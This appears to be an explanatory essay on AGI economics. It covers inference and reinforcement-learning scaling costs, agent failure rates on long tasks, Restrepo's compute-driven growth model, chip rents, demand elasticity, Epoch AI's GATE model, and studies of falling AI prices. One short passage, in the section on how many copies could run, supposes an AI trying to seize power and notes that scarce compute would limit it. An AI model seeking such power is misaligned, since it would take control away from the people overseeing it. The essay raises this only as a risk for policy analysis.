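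While RL was a tiny part of training, scaling it up was worthwhile despite the low return on compute. In Ord's illustration, ten times more RL raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, and improves performance as much as tripling the tokens used on every task. But once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached that point. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Beyond that point, he expected developers to depend on inference for further gains from compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that every kind of compute scaling needs exponentially growing inputs, so none of these gains can continue forever.

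In his reply for Epoch AI, Denain says he would take the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. RL methods have also probably improved a lot since then. Denain cites a study in which one RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as another. If better methods doubled the slope that Ord measured, matching 100 times more inference would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so Denain offers it only as an illustration. He also notes that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was such a small part of the total cost.

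Denain also observes that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. An exchange rate between RL and inference leaves out that contribution. Answers can also get shorter without getting worse. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and in the first section's example GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the output tokens.

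Very long answers may be worse value than Ord's graphs suggest. A model can take in only so much text at once (about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol). Past that limit, it has to work from a compressed summary of what it has already done. Ord guesses that extra tokens would then help somewhat less, and the usual graphs stop before that point. An AGI working on a month-long project would presumably reach the limit many times.

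Denain's objections seriously weaken the case for the 10,000-fold figure, but they are less effective against the claim that hard tasks need long outputs and that somebody has to pay for them on every use. Whether this keeps AGI expensive for long depends on how fast the cost of those outputs falls.

### Long tasks that fail partway

Cheaper tokens might not remove the limit if agents keep failing on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on research-engineering tasks fit reasonably well with a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Under this model, the success rate halves each time the task length increases by the agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. An agent that succeeds on 50% of 1-hour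 tasks would succeed on 25% of 2-hour tasks and about 6% of 4-hour tasks. One possible reason, given in Forethought's edition of the essay, is that a task is a series of steps and each step could end the attempt.

An interactive calculator called *The Half-Life Tax* turns these success rates into costs. Suppose that one attempt costs c dollars per hour of task length, so that an attempt at a task of L hours costs c × L. The agent succeeds with probability 2^(−L/h), so it needs 2^(L/h) attempts on average, and each success costs

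c × L × 2^(L/h)

A person on a wage of w costs w × L. The AI is cheaper when 2^(L/h) is less than w/c, which means when

L < h × log2(w/c)

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours that costs $10 an hour would be cheaper than a person who costs $100 an hour on tasks of up to 33 hours. If the agent's price fell tenfold, to $1 an hour, the limit would rise only to 66 hours, and another tenfold fall would raise it to 100. Each tenfold price cut adds 3.3 half-lives, because log2(10) is about 3.3. On this model, the steep price falls described in the previous section would do little to make AI competitive on month-long projects.

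A longer half-life helps much more than a price cut. If time horizons kept growing fourfold a year, the 33-hour limit would rise to 133 hours after a year with no price cut, and to 266 hours with a tenfold cut. But this assumes that lengthening the horizon doesn't raise the hourly cost, so Ord's question about hourly costs matters here too. If developers lengthened it by raising the cost from $10 to $90 an hour, the AI would be cheaper than the $100-an-hour worker only on tasks of up to 6 hours.

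#### Whether the half-life is constant

Ord no longer believes in the constant half-life. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls as a task goes on, which Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton's model gives a success rate of 2^(−(L/h)^k), where a k of 1 would mean a constant failure rate. The value of k is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

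The change makes a large difference to the cost of long tasks. Here are both models for the same agent as before, with a 10-hour half-life and a price of $10 an hour:

| Task length | Cost of a person | AI cost per success, constant failure rate | AI cost per success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| 20 hours | $2,000 | $800 | $570 |
| 40 hours | $4,000 | $6,400 | $1,970 |
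| 80 hours | $8,000 | $204,800 | $8,940 |

With k at 0.6, the AI beats the person on tasks of up to 74 hours, compared with 33 hours at a constant rate. A tenfold price cut raises the limit to 235 hours, compared with 66 at a constant rate. *The Half-Life Tax* puts k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. At 0.9, the limit before the price cut would be 38 hours, not much higher than at a constant rate.

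METR's own curve, which is log-logistic, is even more favorable to AI on long tasks. The average number of attempts is 1 + (L/h)^b for some constant b, so the cost of a success no longer grows exponentially with length. If b were 1 (chosen for simplicity), the AI would be cheaper than a human on tasks of up to 90 hours at $10 an hour and 990 hours at $1. Hamilton objects that this curve makes failure on short tasks look almost impossible, though even the best systems make some random errors. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's model because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but he reports that METR's curve fits the data slightly better. The claim that price cuts hardly help therefore depends on which curve is right, and that can't be determined from the data.

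The same uncertainty affects short tasks where mistakes have very serious consequences. For the agent with a 10-hour half-life, the constant model implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to about 9 minutes, while Hamilton's model with a k of 0.6 implies it only up to about 30 seconds. Ord thinks that a lot of useful work requires this level of reliability and that the length of task at which agents reach it is deeply uncertain.

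#### Retries, checks and checkpoints

All these sums assume that a failed agent starts the whole task again. Like the first section's sum for failed attempts, they also assume that checking is free and that attempts are independent. In real work, the sums can understate or overstate the cost of agents relative to people. An agent that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail every time, so paying for more attempts is pointless. But an agent that fails early may not use up the full cost of an attempt, and the formula treats the human worker as perfectly reliable, although people sometimes fail too.

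Checkpoints weaken the argument most. Suppose an employer splits the 80-hour task into eight 10-hour pieces and has a person check each one before the next begins. Each piece takes two attempts on average, so the compute costs $1,600. If each attempt needs an hour of checking at $100, that adds $1,600, bringing the total to $3,200. A person doing the whole job would cost $8,000, and an agent that had to complete all 80 hours without checkpoints, at a constant failure rate, would cost more than $200,000. Programmers can often do much of the checking with automatic tests, which cost very little.

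Checking a task piece by piece works only if the task splits cleanly and a checker can tell whether each piece is right. A bad design decision in a large program may not show until the last piece is written, and someone then has to redo the earlier ones. The reliability argument is therefore strongest for long projects whose mistakes stay hidden, which include much senior professional work.

### What the extra time would change

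In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord imagined the price of AGI halving every few months, from $10,000 an hour to $5,000 and so on, with new groups of users joining at each price. If each halving took four months, the fall from $10,000 to $100 would take a little over two years. But he warned that the price would eventually hit a floor, and nobody knows where it is. AI could get stuck at a price too high for almost all tasks until someone made a breakthrough.

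#### Who would use it first

For a while, anyone with $20 a month could use the best AI system in the world. Ord thinks that era has ended, because inference scaling makes the best performance expensive for every user. Rich people and large organisations could then get superhuman advice years before everyone else. He worries most about the AI companies, which might run a model with a million times the usual inference on work that mattered to them, and about their home governments.

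Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, Tunguz relays OpenAI figures showing that the median researcher there spent $14 a day on inference in late March 2026 and more than $600 a day by mid-August. At the 90th percentile, spending was more than $7,000 a day. Few other employers would let an employee spend that much. The figures also give some support to the previous section's suggestion that AI companies would pay for AGI before ordinary employers did.

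#### How many copies could run

At $10,000 an hour, even an AI company could afford very little AGI labour. By Epoch AI's estimate in the first section, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. If it had spent all of that on AGI at $10,000 an hour, it would have bought the work of about 450 people working around the clock. At $10 an hour, the same money would have bought the work of about 450,000.

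Ord's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, pointed out that this would reassure anyone worried about an AI trying to seize power, since there wouldn't be enough compute to run the copies it needed, and Ord agreed. People who stole a model, or downloaded one for free, would also gain less, because they would still need huge amounts of compute to get its best performance. That protection would shrink as prices fell, and a well-resourced government might already have the compute.

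#### What governments could do meanwhile

Researchers could use the wait to study an expensive system and try to understand what motivates it while few copies existed. If the price fell tenfold each year, they could pay $10,000 an hour to examine the kind of system that would cost $10 an hour three years later. Ord also suggests a six-hour demonstration of superhuman intelligence at the United Nations General Assembly, which might be worth paying for even at $1 million an hour. Governments that doubted the forecasts could then put questions to the system directly.

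In a later interview that Wiblin (2026) published, Ord argued for more ambitious measures, including a moratorium on superintelligence and a deal between the United States and China that each could verify. Inspectors could visit data centres, for example, or the two countries could destroy matching numbers of chips. He thinks agreement will become easier if progress is gradual, because people will see the danger as systems become more capable.

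He also gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. A period in which AI was better than people at many things but there was too little compute to run many copies would not count, so he already allows for some of this delay in his forecast.

Two or three years isn't long for work like this. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that even a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he says founding a research field or an organisation also takes years to pay off. A delay caused by running costs would help most if governments had already begun to prepare.

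Governments would also have to know that the delay had started. It begins when a company first has the expensive system, which could be long before the company sells access. Ord points out that many existing rules and voluntary commitments concern released models, so a company could avoid many of them by keeping its strongest system for internal use. He wants governments to ask for more openness about what the best internal models can do.

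A company could get around limits on training compute by taking a model below the limit and running it with far more inference. If one internal project used as much compute as a million ordinary users, an outsider adding up the company's total might not notice. Ord doubts that training limits can solve this problem. He has more hope for tracking where the chips are and requiring cloud companies to know who is using them.

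## The case that total compute sets the pace even when each task is cheap

An hour of AI work could cost very little to provide and still be scarce, because the world's chips can supply only so many hours at once. Some economists therefore expect economic growth after AGI to follow the growth of total compute. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, gives a clear version of this view in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where he examines what would happen to output and wages if AGI existed and the world's computing power kept growing.

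### Restrepo's model

Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. Like the first section's definition, this one sets no limit on price, so an economy could have AGI and still leave a lot of work to people. In the model, people or chips can do each kind of work:

X = L + Q / α

X is the amount of that work that gets done, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. α is much higher for some jobs than others. Restrepo expects a therapist's "human touch", for example, to be replaceable, but only with a very large amount of compute. Better algorithms lower α until it settles at a fixed value, while total compute grows without limit.

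He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires either ever more of it or an ever higher price for it. His examples include producing energy, science, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, design and crafts, and perhaps academic economics.

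In the long run, chips do at least part of the work in every bottleneck. Suppose chips did all the engineering and people did all the policing. As compute grew, engineering would expand while policing stayed the same size, so an extra hour of policing would become more valuable. Once that hour was worth more than the compute needed to automate it, some chips would be switched to policing. Supplementary work may stay with people because its price never rises enough to justify using chips.

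This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, under which two trading partners gain by specialising. Restrepo replies that a large enough partner, which here would be the chips, makes both goods and sets their relative price.

Once chips do some of every bottleneck, each worker is worth the compute that he or she frees for other uses. People and chips can then go into one sum. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

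Y = A × (Q + the sum of α × L over all workers)

where Q is now total compute and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Each worker does whichever of their possible jobs has the highest α, because that saves the most compute, and earns a wage of A × α.

To put numbers on this, suppose that one unit of output takes one unit of routine work and one of expert work. Replacing a person takes 1 unit of compute in routine work and 4 in expert work, and there are 100 people who can do either. Before AGI they split evenly and produce 50 units of output, or 0.5 each. With AGI and plenty of compute, they all do expert work, where they save 4 units each. Since a unit of output takes 5 units of compute, output is (Q + 400) / 5:

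| Total compute | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AGI) | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 280 | 80 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,080 | 80 | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 20,080 | 80 | 0.4% |

The first tenfold increase in compute multiplies output by 7.4 and the next by 9.7. As human work becomes a smaller part of the total, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. Wages rise from 0.5 to 0.8 per person and then stay there, however much the economy grows. Almost all the additional income goes to the owners of compute.

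Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He admits that this argument fails if the zone would have to compete with the rest of the economy for something else scarce, such as land or energy. *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), makes the same point about materials such as rare earth minerals. Such shortages would also weaken the claim that compute sets the pace, since more chips would achieve little without the missing materials.

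#### Two ways to reach the long run

How the economy reaches this long-run outcome depends on whether compute or algorithms are limiting automation. If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate a job before they can afford to, so chips take it over gradually, workers move to other jobs, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, firms automate a job as soon as they learn how. Wages in that job can then fall suddenly, especially if it was the last one its workers could do better than chips.

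This supports part of Ord's argument that expensive AI would give society more time to prepare. Scarce compute would give workers longer to adjust, even if governments did not use the delay well. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit automation in some jobs and algorithms to limit it in others.

### Why a falling cost need not mean a falling price

The argument from falling prices holds only if buyers pay less when a job needs less compute, which may not happen if chips are scarce.

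Suppose an hour of AI work is worth $100 to employers and needs one chip-hour, which costs $2 to provide. If chip owners charged $2, employers would want far more hours than the chips could supply. They would bid up the price until enough of them dropped out. If there were more jobs worth $100 an hour than chip-hours to do them, the price would end up close to $100, and the chip owners would keep nearly $98 an hour after costs.

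That profit gives them a strong reason to build more chips. As they built them, the $100 jobs would run out and the price would fall to the value of the next-best job, perhaps $60, and eventually to $2. How long that took would depend on how quickly the industry could build. Until the price fell, an employer might save almost nothing by replacing a $100-an-hour worker, even though the AI cost only $2 an hour to run.

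The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that if one H100 chip could run a human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries. That is about $29 an hour, or 15 times the spot price (the price of renting a chip at short notice) when he wrote in 2026. The estimate might be low, since the chip could work about four times as many hours a year as a person. But it assumes that an AGI would fit on one H100, and nobody knows whether it would.

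It also depends on engineers keeping their value after millions of artificial ones arrive. Patel compares the artificial engineers to skilled immigrants, who economists generally think do not lower wages in the long run, though he accepts that AI might be too large and sudden a change for the comparison to hold. Commenters on his essay reasonably objected that immigrants, unlike AI workers, buy things, which creates work for others, and that firms can copy an AI worker immediately, whereas economies absorb immigrants over years.

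The reader who pointed out that firms can immediately copy AI workers also objected that an engineer's salary measures the value of a chip's work, and that competition would push the chip's rent well below that value. I think this is right only if competitors can get more chips. While every chip is busy, an owner who charges less than the others attracts more customers than it can serve. The reader accepts that high rents could last as long as shortages of memory, power or manufacturing equipment do.

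Patel also predicts that expensive chips would price out low-value uses such as AI-generated short videos. Several readers replied that the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling too quickly for that to happen. Denain says prices fall five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the price of existing capabilities would recover from a one-off tenfold rise in chip rents in 12 to 17 months, so people would probably keep making short videos with AI. Users of a new AGI would face a more serious problem if rents kept rising as the AGI became more useful.

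### How demand can absorb efficiency gains

How far efficiency gains lower the price of AI work depends on how many more hours of it people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage increase in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price.

Return to the chip-hour that rents for $100, and suppose better software lets it produce ten AI hours instead of one. If the number of chips stays the same, the price of an AI hour has to fall until buyers want ten times as many. With a constant elasticity of e, it falls by a factor of 10^(1/e):

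| Elasticity of demand | New price of an AI hour | New rent of a chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1 | $10 |
| 1 | $10 | $100 |
| 2 | $32 | $316 |

If the price elasticity of demand for AI work is 2, a tenfold gain in efficiency only lowers the price of that work to about a third, and chip owners collect the rest of the gain in higher rents. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same gain lowers the price to a hundredth, and chips lose most of their scarcity value.

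If the industry could instead build any number of chips at a constant cost per chip, the price of an AI hour would fall the full tenfold. With an elasticity of 2, people would buy 100 times as many hours, so the industry would need ten times as many chips despite the better software. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who made the argument about coal in the nineteenth century. With an elasticity of 0.5, people would buy only about three times as many hours, and the industry would need about a third as many chips.

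So the effect needs an elasticity above 1, and there is little direct evidence on whether demand for AI is that elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that it will be, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 when the token price halves, but this figure comes from a simulation and so depends on the simulation's assumptions. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that large price cuts have coincided with growing use, which it calls consistent with a Jevons-like effect. But models also became much more capable over the same period, which would have increased use even at the old prices.

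Demand for any one kind of work can run out. A company that runs payroll once a month wouldn't run it ten times because the software got cheaper, and a drug company with free molecule design would still have to wait for clinical trials. With AGI, demand for AI work as a whole is less likely to run out, because chips no longer needed for payroll can be used for engineering or law. I therefore expect demand for AGI to be more elastic than demand for most individual services, though this alone doesn't show that its elasticity is above 1.

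### Training once and running many copies

In Restrepo's basic model, doubling compute eventually doubles output. In *Train once, deploy many*, Epoch AI argues that output could more than double. A developer with twice the chips can run twice as many copies of its model. It can also use twice as much compute for training, which yields a better model that gets more work out of each unit of inference compute.

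The argument requires two assumptions. With a given model, twice the inference compute gives twice the output. And a developer can swap the two kinds of compute, so that cutting training compute by a factor of x leaves output the same if inference compute rises by a factor of x^c. Together these imply that

output is proportional to I × T^c

where I is inference compute and T is training compute. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1 + c). Epoch AI's earlier work puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, and in that case twice the compute gives four times the output.

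Ord's figures imply different values of c. His assumption that it takes 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training gives a c of 1.5 and a 5.7-fold increase in output. But his estimate for RL, in which it takes 10,000 times more training to match 100 times more inference, gives a c of 0.5 and a 2.8-fold increase. If developers now have to rely on RL for further progress, the bonus from training may be much smaller than in Epoch AI's main example.

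The swap also has limits. Epoch AI says it usually works over a few factors of ten. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a developer can scale both kinds of compute together to keep their ratio within that range. Eventually, though, more training would stop improving performance on a given task. For instance, no model could produce a token with less than about one arithmetic operation. Each doubling of compute could therefore more than double the returns for a while, but not forever.

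#### The condition about prices

Output in this formula means a quantity, such as lines of code of a certain quality. The conclusion about economic value depends on Epoch AI's assumption that prices are stable. If c is 1, doubling compute produces four times as much code, but if the elasticity of demand for code is 2, selling it all halves the price. The total value of the code then doubles, as it would in Restrepo's model. With a lower elasticity, the value less than doubles. If c is 0.5, the elasticity would have to be above 3 for the value to more than double.

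Stable prices are a poor assumption when AI does only one kind of work, but a much more reasonable one when it does every kind, because if an economy makes twice as much of everything, there is no particular reason for the price of any one thing to collapse. Increasing returns in money therefore seem more likely after AI has automated nearly all bottlenecks than while it is flooding a few markets.

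Epoch AI also considers an economy in which AIs build the chips they run on. Every doubling of the chips also doubles training compute, so growth keeps speeding up. But Epoch AI calls many of the assumptions unrealistic, since chips in this model never wear out and nothing else limits production. Restrepo also finds that output grows faster than compute when AGI does science. Output's growth rate is 1 + 1/β times that of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a β of 2, output would grow 1.5 times as fast as compute, but growth would explode only if compute did.

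### What happens when compute attracts investment

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model its production. Epoch AI had already tried this in GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, research into better hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner aims to maximize people's consumption over time, giving less weight to the distant future.

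The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out how compute turns into growth:

1. Investment buys chips, and research makes both chips and software more efficient. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware improves only new ones.
2. The planner uses some of this compute to train larger models. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of training compute, until it reaches 100%.
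3. The rest runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Their number is the compute devoted to a task divided by the compute that one worker's output requires.
4. People do the tasks that AI can't, and the resulting output pays for the next round of investment.

The planner can't buy unlimited chips. Costs rise steeply with the speed of expansion, since a chip factory takes around two years to build. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and both hardware and software efficiency are limited.

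*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The planner in the paper's model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. In a version with three added obstacles, growth still reaches 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. In that version, developers invest less in research because they don't capture all of its benefits, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers can't change jobs.

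Nobody invested anything like $25 trillion in 2025, and Potlogea and Ho are not sure why the gap is so large. They list possible reasons, including investors' doubts about future regulation and the chance that the model is wrong. They also think the model's default figure of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* were taken aback by it. Epoch AI says in its guide to the model that the results depend on many assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

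GATE is more useful for showing what might limit growth. Its tasks complement each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. At the default strength of this effect, and if people can move to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would raise the economy's effective labour supply only about 2.5-fold. The limit rises to 5.8-fold at 50% of tasks and about 345-fold at 90%. While AI could do only half of all tasks, using more chips to run copies of it would eventually help little, and the planner would need the chips to train models that could do the other half.

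This fits Restrepo's account, in which compute sets the pace only after it can do every bottleneck task. But GATE assumes that enough compute eventually automates any task, and that AI needs no robots or other equipment to replace people in physical work. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) lists the omission of this equipment as one cause of the model's unrealistic predictions. If some essential tasks needed a different kind of breakthrough, the lack of it could hold back growth even while chips sat idle.

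### What counts as compute

These models use "compute" for different things, which changes what it means for compute to set the pace:

| Model | Meaning of compute | Treatment of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Calculations the world's chips can do | Better algorithms lower α, which eventually stops falling |
| *Train once, deploy many* | Calculations spent on training and inference | More training gets more output from each calculation |
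| GATE | Calculations multiplied by software efficiency | Better software counts as more compute, up to a ceiling |

In the first two, more or better chips add to compute but better software does not. GATE uses effective compute, which doubles if software doubles the work that each calculation can do, even with no new chips. Under this measure, compute limits the amount of AI work almost by definition. The claim that chips set the pace is more informative, but it can be false while efficiency keeps improving.

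Efficiency gains have been large enough to matter. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language model training as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, or about threefold a year.

If better algorithms halve the compute needed to replace a person in both kinds of work, then by Restrepo's equation, output in the numerical example rises from 280 to 480 with the same 1,000 units of compute. Doubling the number of chips would have the same effect. Each unit of compute earns twice as much, but wages stay at 0.8. The price of having an AI do the same expert work also stays at 0.8, because the work takes half as much compute at twice the price.

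In Restrepo's account of the long run, AI work costs as much as the wage for the same work, so efficiency gains alone don't make AGI far cheaper than people. They make the economy richer by allowing more work to get done. Until then, AI can still be much cheaper than people at particular jobs, if there are enough chips.

Computing power could take about 2 years or about 12 to match all human work, depending on how much computing a person's work requires and how fast hardware and software improve. Restrepo equates one person's work with 10^15 to 10^18 calculations a second, based on rough estimates of the brain's computing power. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents can do about 2 × 10^22, so matching the work of 8 billion people would require 400 to 400,000 times as much computing power. If computing power tripled every year, as Patel expects for the next year or two, this would take about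 5 to 12 years. If software also became ten times more efficient each year, it would take about 2 to 4 years, or about 3 to 10 if the software gains stopped after one year.

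## How prices have moved for old and new capabilities

Published estimates of how fast the price of a given level of AI capability falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Part of this spread arises because the studies measure the prices of different things, but some of it reflects real disagreement.

Nearly all estimates of price trends measure some version of the fixed-capability price, which is the price of reaching a target score. METR (2026) points out that this price is undefined for a model that can't reach the score no matter how much is spent.

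### What each study measured

The widest range of price declines comes from a 2025 analysis by Ben Cottier and three colleagues at Epoch AI. They used well-known models' scores on six benchmarks as milestones and tracked the price per token of models that could match each one. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all milestones, the rate ranged from 9 to 900 times a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Cottier's team were less sure those would last. According to Epoch AI's review of 2025, the comparison covers April 2023 to March 2025.

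Some prices in this data fell without a new model. Between November 2021 and September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3 from $60 to $20 per million tokens. Six months later, it charged $2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 68% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 44% for GPT-3. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

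Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. They multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time, so that a wordy model would look as expensive as it really was. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. On this basis, the price of a given score fell by these factors each year between April 2024 and November 2025:

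- 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, the science exam (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5)
- 11.7 on mathematics problems in the style of AIME (5.3 to 25.9)
- 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs (0.7 to 32)

The software result is the closest of the three to paid work, but it has by far the weakest evidence. It is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose.

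The 13-fold figure used in earlier sections comes from Roodman's report with Luke Emberson. For each of five benchmarks, they looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date since 2023, across different models, effort settings and token limits. Comparing token prices alone would miss some of the savings, because a strong new model on a low effort setting can be the cheapest way to match an old model on a high one.

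The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond is a poor summary of the trend. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of scoring 75% fell from 30 cents a question to about 0.04 cents, a rate of more than 80-fold a year and six times the average they report. The start date also looks wrong. They say OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, but it released the smaller o3-mini that day and o3 in April. If they priced o3, the fall took about 15 months and was even faster.

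Their comparisons with other technologies also need some care. AI got cheaper "six times faster" than compute in the sense that one year's fall in AI prices, by a factor of 13, roughly equals six years' fall in compute prices, by a factor of 1.51 each year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the electricity series stops in 1973 and that the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations.

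Unlike the others, Zhu asks how a statistical agency would measure the price of AI, and answers with an average over everything on sale. In the paper's November 2026 version, the price per token at a given level of capability fell only about 40% (1.7-fold) a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Cottier's team) | A token from a model that matches a milestone | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9x to 900x |
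| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, using models with the best mix of score and price | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
| Roodman and Emberson | A benchmark question, by the cheapest route to a given score | Since 2023 | About 13x |
| Zhu | A token at a given capability, averaged over the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7x (1.4x to 2.4x across methods) |

### How a hedonic index works

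Zhu's index is hedonic, meaning it adjusts prices for quality. Researchers have long used hedonic indices for computers, where this year's machine costs about as much as last year's but does more.

Suppose that in January a market offers two AI models, a weak one at $2 per million tokens and a strong one at $8. By June neither price has changed, but a rival has launched a second strong model at $2. Three reasonable methods then give three different answers:

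| Method | What it follows | Change from January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | The price of each model already on sale | None |
| Hedonic index | The average price of a given quality | 33% fall |
| Cheapest adequate model | The lowest price of a strong model | 75% fall |

The matched-model index misses the newcomer because it has no earlier price to compare. The cheapest-model method looks at nothing except the newcomer. The hedonic index uses all the prices. It fits a line relating price to capability, lets the line sit at a different height each month, and reports how far the line has dropped. In symbols,

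log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

where β is how much more the market charges for a better model and δ is the height of the line in a given month. Zhu estimates the line over 13 months at a time, because the premium for a better model changes, and then joins the results together.

The method needs a single capability score for each AI model, which Zhu derives from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. He uses a statistical model from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model. This makes it possible to compare two AI models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

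The average natural log of posted prices rose by 0.07 a year, but the models on sale improved so much that the log price at constant quality fell by 0.51 a year, which is a 40% fall in price. A matched-model index of the same market fell only 7% a year. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

The fall therefore comes in steps, with half of it in February and September 2025. OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano accounted for about 43% of the September drop, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 for about a third of February's. Between January and July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 5%, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Seven months is a short time for a series that moves in jumps, so this is weak evidence that the trend has stopped. PYMNTS reported in August that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices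 within six weeks, and some of those cuts may have come too late for Zhu to count.

The November version also corrects the paper's earlier results. The first version gave a fall of 0.73 a year and said that the price per completed task had stopped falling. The 0.73 figure included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Most of the listings changed when the source changed, and the index dropped sharply, but the median price change among the 203 models listed with a price in both July and August was zero. Zhu now ends the period in July and has withdrawn the claim about completed tasks. At the corrected rate, a hundredfold fall would take about nine years, up from 6.3.

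### Why the estimates differ

How fast a capability's price falls seems to depend most on how new the capability is. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price of the highest band fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a level is first reached, though the Hindustan Times notes that the pattern is pronounced in only three of their five benchmarks. Studies that focus on recent milestones will therefore find faster price declines than studies that average over the whole market.

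Most of the gap between Zhu and the others doesn't seem to come from following the average model instead of the cheapest. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. Among models better than the January 2025 median, the lowest price fell just 1.6-fold a year. Among those better than three-quarters of the January 2025 market, it fell 2.3-fold a year, though only seven models were that good at the start and the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.3. A typical model could already reach the first of these levels in early 2025, and the rate there is close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for their lowest band. This suggests that even the lowest price for old, modest abilities may be falling quite slowly.

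Estimates of how fast prices fall are higher when they include only the cheapest models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7-fold to 7-fold on mathematics. They suspect that many of the added models have other strengths, such as speed, that the benchmarks don't measure.

#### Tokens and tasks

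It is not unusual for cheap tokens to lead to expensive tasks, as they did in the first section's examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight leading reasoning models on nine kinds of task and compared the total costs with the list prices. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more to use, which implies that it used the equivalent of about five and a half times as many tokens.

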